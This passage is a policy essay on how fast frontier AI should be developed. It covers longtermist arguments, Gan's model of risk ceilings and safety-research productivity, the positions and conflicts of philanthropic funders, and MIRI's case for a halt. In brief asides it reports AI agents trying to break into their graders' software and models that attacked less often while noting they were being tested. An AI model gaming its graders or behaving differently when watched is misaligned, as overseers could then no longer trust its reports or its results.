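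MacAskill prefers to keep such choices open. He wants society to reach what he calls viatopia, where existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully. *Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes that once AI crosses an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. This is much shorter than the decades in the table above, but the pause is meant for deciding who governs what comes next, and safety research may need far longer.

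The main weakness of MacAskill's argument is that nobody knows how to raise the quality of the distant future by even one point. He calls this the strongest objection to his view, and because of it he ranks the two goals as roughly equal despite the 36-fold difference in scale. The 10% figure is also a judgement about how far any likely future would fall short of the best one, and he thinks people today can hardly picture that best future.

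### Discounting, prediction and the people alive now

Even a low discount rate sharply reduces Bostrom's figure. If well-being loses 1% of its weight each year, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to about one year, instead of 10 million. At 3%, it justifies about four months.

Ord accepts discounting for money, because later generations will probably be richer and get less from each dollar, but he rejects it for well-being. He says that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches someone else, such as a future generation, and that most moral philosophers see no reason to count people for less because they were born later. He allows that people may not be around to enjoy distant benefits. But it is clearer to include that risk directly in the calculation, as with the background risk above, because the calculation can then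 reflect policies that change the risk. This is persuasive, although a government that discounts the future anyway will get an answer closer to the one for people alive today.

Other critics doubt that anyone can predict effects so far ahead. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) supports faster development mainly because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of living people. He says that people almost never ask him about the next billion years except when the subject is AI, and that in nearly every other area they accept that very distant consequences are extremely hard to foresee.

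Extinction is easier to reason about than most distant effects. It could happen within decades, people could prevent it, and it would be permanent. To predict its effect on the year 3000, one only has to predict whether it happens this century. This reply does not support the claim that a delay would lower the risk, or MacAskill's hope of improving the values of a remote civilisation, and Barnett's doubt is much stronger against both.

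For the first years of a wait, the interests of living people and future generations mostly agree. Cutting the risk that everyone dies by one percentage point saves 80 million living people on average, which is more than die from all causes in a year. The last charge against longtermists, that they would sacrifice living people for people who may never exist, therefore applies mainly to longer waits.

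If AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch for people alive today is after about 15 years, allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age. The best time for civilisation is after 38 years. In the 23 years between, AI risk falls from about 10% to 1%, and nearly 1.4 billion people would die at today's rate. A utilitarian following Bostrom's 2003 argument would accept all of those deaths, since under that argument safety is "priority number one, two, three and four".

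Few longtermists have to go that far. MacAskill says that caring about the long-run future does not require maximising good outcomes at any cost, and that special obligations to living people also count. In his view, these obligations generally favour work on survival, because a catastrophe would kill living people too. Carlsmith calls it "a morally glaring omission" to ignore future people, but he concludes only that a wise world would probably wait for several years. A government that gave some weight to both living and future people would launch somewhere between the two dates. It would still have to tell patients who would die during the extra wait that the delay was mostly for the sake of other people.

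## What extra time would buy

The best length of delay, whether for living people or for future generations, depends on how fast the danger from AI falls in the meantime. The calculations so far assumed that it falls by 1%, 10% or 50% a year, but nobody has measured the real rate. If the rate is close to zero, patients would die during a delay that made almost nobody safer.

### Why the date of a pause matters

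When people proposed a halt in 2023, Amodei wanted to know what anyone would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. He thinks looking for alignment faults in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he expects a lot from another year or two.

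But some preparations can be made without a capable model to study. It takes years to secure data centres, train inspectors and pass laws. *We're Not Ready*, an essay from 2023, argued that adequate protection would need better information security as well as alignment breakthroughs whose timing nobody could predict. Its author would have chosen a worldwide pause at that time. Amodei's own writing gives this reply some support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he illustrates how slowly political institutions act by comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

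If a six-month halt in 2023 had delayed every later model by six months, lawmakers would have gained six months before AI reached any given level of capability, just as they would from a six-month halt today. Alignment researchers would have gained much less, because they would have spent the time on models from which they could learn little. Amodei's argument is therefore strong for alignment research but weak for lawmaking. Still, governments could have started most of the legal work in 2023 without a halt, and they seldom act quickly before something goes wrong.

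People also disagree about how much a year or two would achieve now. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

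### A model of safety research

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan treats the disagreement as a question about how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan asks what a government can promise when it does not know the answer. The government would like to promise a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe. It would also like to promise that no level of capability arrives more than a year late, because a rival could overtake it during a longer delay.

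The model covers a frontier company's progress from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The company uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months. Better AI also speeds up capability research, so the company covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

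Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

monthly danger = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

The two dangers in brackets are state risk and step risk. When 5% of compute goes to safety, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later danger. Putting all the compute into safety would give the research 20 times as much but make it only 2.7 times as fast, because extra compute brings diminishing returns.

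In Gan's scenario the ceiling on danger is 0.049 a month, or a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month at a steady rate. Just running the final model without any safety knowledge carries a danger of 2.82 a month. This figure can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and it means catastrophe would come after about eleven days on average. To reach the ceiling, the company must cut the danger 57-fold, which takes about 5.8 halvings. With all compute on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole cut takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, counting 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

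Safety research could therefore be somewhat less productive than Gan assumes, but it would need to be at least 57% as productive. If it were half as productive, the cut would take more than 34 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

Even 57% is too optimistic, because a company that puts all its compute into safety never develops anything. Gan therefore proposes a plan called learn-then-replay. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research while its total compute quadruples. It then follows the original 18-month development schedule, which now takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and puts the rest into safety. The company can keep both promises under this plan if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed figure.

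At 69% productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. Full speed carries a 75% risk at the higher productivity and, by the model's formulas, would carry a risk of about 88% at 69% productivity.

Customers get no service for 30 months in exchange for this safety. Gan puts the loss at 13% of the value of five years of service, which seems small only because services improve so much later; the first two years account for about 7% of the five-year total. A company with no revenue for two and a half years would also struggle to pay for compute that doubles every six months, but in the model the doubling continues regardless.

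Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would greatly reduce the value lost by keeping the promises. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, the company could keep both promises with 7.5 months of pure safety research. It would then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The loss would fall to 4.1% of five-year value, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. The risk at that productivity would again be 8%.

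### Which numbers are judgements

The assumed productivity of safety research is itself a judgement, based on forecasters' guesses rather than measurement. Gan models the AI Futures Project's options for slowing AI. The project guessed that a full-speed transition would carry a 75% risk and that a regime of outside safety assessments would cut it to about 40%. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and calculates how much danger each month of research must remove to get from 75% to 40%, which gives the 8.3% a month above.

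The 18 months, the number of frontier companies and the year of permitted delay also come from the AI Futures Project. Gan chose the split of compute and the diminishing returns for illustration.

Many people would put the full-speed risk far below 75%. Gan reports that the required productivity stays the same at 25%, 10% or 5%, but only because the ceiling falls in proportion. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 0.049, the final danger would have to fall only by a factor of four, and about six months of all-out safety research would be enough at the assumed productivity.

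Learn-then-replay also needs early discoveries to keep protecting people from much stronger models. If half of that knowledge stopped working by the end, the plan would fail at the assumed productivity. Staying within the ceiling also doesn't guarantee a low overall risk, since a company that stayed exactly at 0.049 a month for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. The plan's risk is much lower because its danger stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

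If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse. In one example, Gan limits capability research to 7.7% of compute, which stretches the 18 months to 30. The company takes the same steps as before but spends longer with each dangerous model, and the risk rises by 5.4 percentage points.

A government could drop the deadline and enforce only the ceiling, in which case lower productivity would lengthen the delay. In Gan's simulations, the delay is a year at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. But at half the assumed productivity, keeping to the ceiling raises the total risk of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points compared with full speed, because the company spends so much longer with dangerous models. Fixed minimum shares of compute for safety research and customers are more dependable when the research works. They lower the risk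 by 15 to 71 points across all ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tries.

### Learning whether AI is dangerous

Extra time may also help people find out how dangerous a technology is, even if they do not learn to make it safer. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy whose industries can switch, one by one, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with the technology's capability, and some industries cannot switch back.

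In one example, people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance, which falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to let the least dangerous industries switch to the new technology first and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

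If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. Although a better technology is worth having sooner, faster improvement also means greater damage if an industry gets stuck with the technology after a disaster. It also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total.

The result holds only when the damage would exceed what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption in industries where the possible damage is smaller. Their model also fits loss of control poorly. It treats the new technology as one thing that is either disastrous or not, while AI companies replace their systems every few months. Years without a catastrophe from weak systems are little evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

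The model also assumes that people learn at the same speed regardless of how much they use the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) instead considers the case where regulators discover harms mainly through real use. Faster adoption then reveals the harms sooner, which generally favours speeding up, especially when people can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, concludes that a pause makes sense only if people can learn about the harms during it.

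People learn both by doing and by waiting. OpenAI discovered what its swarm of agents would do by running them, and METR needed weeks afterwards to work out why they had done it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in a model where a company decides how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more than society does from success or suffers less from disaster.

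Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the company may scale up in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself, using only the information it has, and forbids the company to go any faster. They prove that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however strongly it is tempted to hurry.

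Intuitively, the company has more reason to hurry than society does. If it goes as fast as the limit allows, development follows the path the regulator planned. It would go more slowly only if it expected to learn something worth waiting for, and evidence that makes an overeager company hesitate should worry everyone else even more. The regulator can therefore leave the company free to slow down at any time.

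A second theorem shows that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that never gives the regulator a reason to switch to another rule later. This matters because a company may ignore a limit it expects the government to abandon.

Neither theorem establishes what speed is safe. The limit could be zero for a while, so a halt would count as an adaptive speed limit. To set the limit, a regulator still needs to know how much harm the technology could do and how quickly evidence will arrive.

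### Evidence from alignment research

The behaviour of recent models is only indirect evidence of whether alignment research is working. In the UK institute's hacking scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5. This may show that alignment training is working, but the newer models also wrote more often that they were being tested.

METR's reviewers agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than their alignment training. It is therefore unclear how well the same training would protect people from stronger models.

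Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger safety research removes. Amodei argues that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism, but says that regulators still have no number they can rely on.

A government cannot determine from this evidence whether productivity is 40% or 100% of the figure Gan assumes. When a model attacks less often in one test, researchers still don't know how much less likely it is to take over, if at all. To estimate productivity, they would have to follow a safety method through several generations of models and measure how much of its effect survives, preferably with tests the developers had never seen.

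### Whether AI can do the safety work

Carlsmith thinks human researchers are too few and too slow to solve the harder versions of the alignment problem. If AI systems can do most of the research, a year might be enough for work that would otherwise take decades. How long a pause must last to be useful therefore depends heavily on whether people can trust AI to do this research.

METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI already speeds up AI research considerably. But AI's research ability can also improve capabilities, so safety research will catch up only if companies direct enough of that ability towards safety.

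An AI doing safety research might also produce poor work that looks good. OpenAI's agents tried to break into the software that graded them. A system that mainly pursued a high score could produce safety research that convinces its graders without making anyone safer.

Suppose an AI system did all the safety research and 40% of its results were worthless. Productivity would drop to 60% of what it should be. In Gan's scenario, learn-then-replay requires 69%, so a year of delay would no longer be enough for that plan.

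A hidden fault in the research could do more harm than a known shortfall, because the company would believe it had protection it lacked. People can check the work, but checking uses the scarce human time the AI was meant to save.

Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous", and he doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI's help, to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks building AIs that can do this research safely and effectively is plausible enough to deserve the main effort.

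If people cannot trust AI with alignment research, they need a much longer pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose using the time to make humans more intelligent, so that the enhanced humans can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it depends on changing biological brains, because scientists must first develop the methods and the enhanced people must then do the research. Copies of human brains running on computers would do the research faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that technology.

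A pause that relies on AI researchers needs different rules. It has to leave them compute and allow the use of quite capable models, while forbidding companies to train better ones.

### Slowing early or late

Gan's model can also compare dates for a 12-month pause during the 18-month transition. During the pause, capability research stops and its compute goes to safety. The company then resumes its original schedule, a year late. The risk without a pause is 75% in each case.

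| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

An early pause does well because its discoveries protect people from then on, and because the model the company keeps running during the pause is still fairly safe. Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when later models make research more productive and much of the early knowledge would no longer work. Even then, it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

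This is consistent with the view Amodei held in 2023. The model's transition starts with AI that can already do all of software engineering, far beyond anything that existed then. His comparison with bacteria also implies much more than a threefold gain in productivity. Together, the arguments support slowing down soon after models become worth studying, and according to Amodei they now are.

Voters and companies may tolerate only one long pause, and if it comes too early, they may refuse another when the danger is greater. But Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that a technology's harms may be harder to fix once it has reached a large scale. Carlsmith expects the first years of a pause to be the most valuable, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. He prefers limits that apply again at each level of capability to a single pause after which the race resumes.

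The window for starting a late pause is also narrow. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, but with a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month, Gan finds that a 12-month pause meets both conditions only if it starts between month 13.5 and month 15.8. Before then, too little of what researchers learn would still work on the final models, and after that the danger would already have passed the ceiling. A government would therefore have about ten weeks to act, which is how long passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the Senate hearing at which METR testified.

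## What philanthropic funders think about the pace

Redwood Research, the safety group that helped METR investigate OpenAI's agents during those ten weeks, depends on donations. In November 2025 it received $36 million from Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that such infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He said that several governments now have AI safety institutes, but that they have struggled to keep their staff.

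Donors pay for much of the safety research, policy work and campaigning outside the AI companies, so their views on pace affect which plans and experts are ready when a government decides to act. But a funder's official position, its leaders' opinions and the work it funds can differ, and critics often infer one from another.

### Coefficient Giving's official position

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna created Coefficient, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest source of money is the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own, as Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Coefficient's giving at more than $8 billion since 2014. The money has gone to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective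 altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for ways to do the most good. Berger expects Coefficient to give away about $2 billion in 2026.

Coefficient Giving writes on the page for its AI fund, *Navigating Transformative AI*, that advances in AI "could benefit people enormously" but also pose serious risks, including loss of control. People who want faster development and people who want a halt could both agree with that. In October 2024 Open Philanthropy wrote that it had no "institutional view" on AI because its staff and grantees often disagreed. It appears to have published no position on pacing since then, even in 2026, when employees and leaders of AI companies were publicly asking for slower progress.

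### What its leaders have said

In a 2023 essay, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote in a personal capacity that he preferred a worldwide pause. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were going. His preference was for governments to stop general improvements in AI and production of the most useful chips. Development would resume when researchers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then stop again. He thought this might take decades.

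Karnofsky was much less sure that anyone should campaign for a pause, because the campaign might produce only a partial one. He thought a US law against larger training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without international enforcement. But an executive order seemed bad to him if it was patchily enforced and the next president would probably cancel it. He put more hope in responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop if their models become too dangerous for the protections in place. People could support these policies even if they disagreed about the size of the risk.

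His wife is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that he led development of the scaling policy Anthropic announced in February 2026, which dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Those commitments were what had attracted him to such policies in 2023. According to Transformer, he now argues for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down.

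Some campaigners thought the people around Open Philanthropy were hiding their real views. In 2023 Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company called Conjecture, and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of lying by publicly endorsing scaling policies while privately believing that progress should stop. One commenter replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy believed in stopping at all, and worried that critics would treat ordinary disagreement as dishonesty. The accusation does not fit Karnofsky, who published his preference for a pause together with his reasons for supporting something weaker. It is harder to know whether it fitted his colleagues, because Open Philanthropy had no institutional view that outsiders could compare with their private opinions.

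Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent statement from Coefficient Giving's leadership on the pace of AI development. He came from global health work and at first doubted that AI risk work was as important as his colleagues thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow down. By March 2026 he had come to see continued fast progress as "the default path rather than an aberration", though he adds in a footnote that this kind of extrapolation is also how bubbles form.

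This is a forecast, and Berger does not say whether he would like progress to be slower. He writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it spreads its grants across work that seems useful in many possible futures. One team is preparing in case very powerful AI arrives soon.

Moskovitz was more direct in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* in October 2025, saying that "the better way to go fast is to go slow". He expected something bad to happen at the current pace, after which public fear would hold the technology back and hurt the AI companies and the firms that use their products. He also distanced himself from the people who wanted a pause, pointing out that he had not signed their letter.

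On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he went further. He said in a statement to the *New York Times* that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing" (reproduced in Matrice Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). Calling for a slower pace doesn't contradict his earlier doubts about a pause. This is his personal view. He told Stratechery that he sometimes disagreed with the programme officers who recommend the grants, and that he had lacked the time to debate them while running the software company Asana. He stepped down as its chief executive in 2025, partly to spend more time on AI safety.

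Carlsmith, Cotra and Tom Davidson, three of the staff who thought hardest about pace, left in 2025. Davidson had studied how quickly AI might take over its own development. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design the character of its models (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith 2025). Berger writes that he is sad to lose them and may rebuild a research team, because even a good theoretical paper on AI safety is far from a plan for funding it.

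### What its grants imply

Coefficient's funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Berger says better models had made experiments more feasible, so the main shortages were now of money and people rather than promising ideas. The $157 million was at most 16% of Coefficient's total giving that year, though it also funds other AI work, such as policy.

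These figures are very weak evidence of the pace Coefficient would prefer. A donor who thinks nobody can slow AI down will want safety research to move as fast as possible, but a donor who hopes for a pause will also want that research, because a pause would achieve little without it. Only someone who thought the danger was negligible or the research was useless would have no reason to fund it.

Grants that affect the speed of AI development would be better evidence of funders' views on pace. Moskovitz told Stratechery that "we certainly were involved in the chip exports", meaning the American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions aim to slow Chinese developers while leaving American developers free to advance. Coefficient has not funded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt. This looks more like support for an American lead than for a general slowdown, but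 two examples are weak evidence, and a funder can turn down a group because it doubts the group's methods.

In 2019 Coefficient also gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, and recent ones have had around 100. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, who discloses that his wife works at MATS, says they make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. A grant meant to make AI safer can therefore also supply frontier companies with the skilled staff they need to release new models with confidence.

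Most of Coefficient's work has little to do with restraining technology. It helped pay for late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, and Berger credits its health grants with saving more than 100,000 lives. It has a fund for economic growth in poorer countries and another for housing, science and growth in rich ones. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which finds cost-effective health charities, to $1 billion. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call for proposals that offers $10–30 million for work on what advanced AI will mean for health in low- and middle-income countries. The call excludes projects that simply build new AI health tools.

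The health grants are relevant to how fast AI should be developed because they reduce the harm a delay would cause. For example, a child who gets a malaria vaccine this year does not have to wait for a better one designed by AI.

### Funders who want more restraint, and some who want less

The Future of Life Institute, which Anthony Aguirre heads, has an official position on the pace of AI development. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling on developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The institute also makes grants, which are consistent with its stated views.

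One of its co-founders, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, signed the 2023 letter even though he had led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and owned part of a company he was asking to pause. He supplies most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, but several recommenders judge the applications separately, and a formula combines their valuations. The fund's grants are therefore a better guide to its recommenders' views than to his.

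The OpenAI Foundation has a different kind of influence because it appoints OpenAI's board and could in principle slow the company down. It received about 26% of the company when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience, which means preparing society for the harms AI may cause. Neither purpose commits it to speeding up or slowing down frontier AI development. Berger told Smith that the foundation's priorities overlap with Coefficient's, and that it had hired one of his colleagues to lead its work on using AI against disease.

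Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation help wealthy people give to AI safety. EA Funds launched a Transformative AI Fund in 2026, led by a former head of Astralis's AI grants. None of these three is known for a public position on pace, and they can serve donors who disagree about it. The big general foundations have mostly focused on other questions about AI. In October 2025, ten of them, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million for Humanity AI, a programme to give ordinary people more say in how AI develops.

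The donors who most clearly oppose restrictions spend their money on elections. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first to back Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-level regulation of AI and started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. These are political donations rather than charity, but politicians may well notice a hostile campaign in their own district sooner than they notice a research grant.

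### The money from the share offerings

All of these budgets may soon look small. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that share offerings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend about $37 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two offerings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that AI safety groups' next wave of funding depends on the success of the companies they worry about.

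Anthropic went public first. It raised $81.3 billion from the public and $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is nearly 700 times what Coefficient spent on technical safety in 2025. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund if stockholders approve.

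The value of these promises depends on a volatile share price. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and that its value had fallen towards $1 trillion by 28 November. If the number of shares stays the same, the promises are worth roughly the following.

| Value of Anthropic | Founders' 80% pledge | 5% for the public benefit fund |
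|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (offering price) | $112 billion | $75 billion |
| $1.76 trillion (first day's close) | $131 billion | $88 billion |
| $1 trillion (late November) | $75 billion | $50 billion |

Charities can't count on these sums yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thinks the sense of peril and promise around AI may lead this group to give sooner. Charities connected to effective altruism also remember 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and some of them had to return its founder's grants.

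The promises give people who care about charity a reason to want Anthropic's shares to rise. If a slowdown cut the company's value from $1 trillion to $800 billion, the founders' pledge would shrink by $15 billion, almost 100 times Coefficient's technical safety grants for 2025. A founder who did not mind becoming less rich might still hesitate to support a slowdown that took $15 billion away from malaria charities.

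The public benefit fund increases the effect. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. If the company's value rose by 50% and the board added the shares, the fund's stake would grow from 5% to 7% and be worth 2.1 times as much. Anthropic has ruled out using this stock for lobbying or political donations, but the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic both profits from growth and controls the giving.

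A slowdown would not necessarily lower Anthropic's share price, however. If one company slows down alone, it may lose customers to its rivals. If a law slows every frontier company equally, it may protect the leaders from newcomers and save them money they would have spent on racing. A donor with Anthropic shares therefore has more reason to oppose a slowdown by Anthropic alone than to oppose a rule that binds everyone.

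### Too close to the companies, or paying for alarm

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A milder criticism concerns future donors. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has observed that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to such reviewers. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, though he expects Anthropic's staff mostly to honour their pledges.

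Bass (2026), a critic of AI safety groups, argued on X that the same money funds both the people raising alarm about AI and the evaluators who offer to address the risk. He claims that Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock, most of its portfolio, and that evaluators such as METR therefore depend on Anthropic's growth. He also objects to grants for journalism about AI risk. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, is unhappy that the IPO has made so many people with ties to effective altruism rich.

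Part of Bass's story is easy to confirm. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. In early 2025 they moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit, but their spokesman would not name it. If Bass is right about where the shares are, a 30% fall in Anthropic's price would cost Good Ventures more than $2 billion, about as much as Coefficient expects to give away in all of 2026. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between AI companies than others do. That would be more convincing if the couple named the nonprofit.

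Bass goes too far when he writes that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with on major risk decisions. This rule does not exclude money from a foundation that owns AI shares, so METR could still have an indirect interest. But METR published its criticisms of Anthropic's risk reporting in the weeks before the offering, which an evaluator protecting the company's share price would probably not have done. Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies, and some safety groups have no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

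Both criticisms can be partly right. A donor who owned Anthropic shares might fund warnings about AI in general, and evaluators whose approval reassures customers, but refuse to fund anyone who wanted to stop Anthropic itself. Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic to slow down counts against this theory, although a statement costs him far less than a large grant to a group like Elmore's would.

Ben Thompson, who interviewed Moskovitz for Stratechery, thinks the Biden administration believed too much of the safety movement's rhetoric and damaged relations with China by acting as if powerful AI were about to arrive. He told Moskovitz that by giving people in that movement millions, "you're sort of enabling the whole lot of them". Moskovitz replied that he funds particular organisations for particular projects and that effective altruists disagree with one another about nearly all of this. He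 accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the chip restrictions, but said he supported acting early because powerful AI might come soon. He also thought most of the policy work his organisation had paid for had made no progress.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests, and the legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or take someone off a case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules can deal with a programme officer whose husband works at an AI company, but they do much less about a conflict that comes with the donor's money, or about the shared outlook of people who move between the funder, the evaluators and the companies. Coefficient has admitted that it provides too large a share of AI safety funding, and has asked other donors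 to correct its blind spots. The most likely new donors are Anthropic's employees, who often have a similar outlook. Transformer, which reported most of this, also gets most of its money from Coefficient, as its article discloses.

Donors could remove much of the financial conflict by selling their AI shares and investing the money elsewhere before they decide what to fund. They would then lose nothing if a slowdown hurt the companies, though charities would miss any later rise in the share price. When Anthropic let its staff sell some shares in early 2026, buyers reportedly struggled to find sellers because so many employees thought the company was worth more than its market valuation.

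## Proposals to halt development

PauseAI US belongs to a movement that wants companies to stop building more capable AI rather than build it more slowly. Some of the movement's most detailed plans come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. According to its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the institute worked on technical alignment until mid-2023 and has since moved towards policy and public communication.

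### The argument for stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also write for MIRI, but they think a 10% chance of extinction would be reason enough to stop. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

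1. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.
2. People could not undo a failure.
3. Safety research will not catch up while capabilities keep growing.
4. So development must stop until it does.

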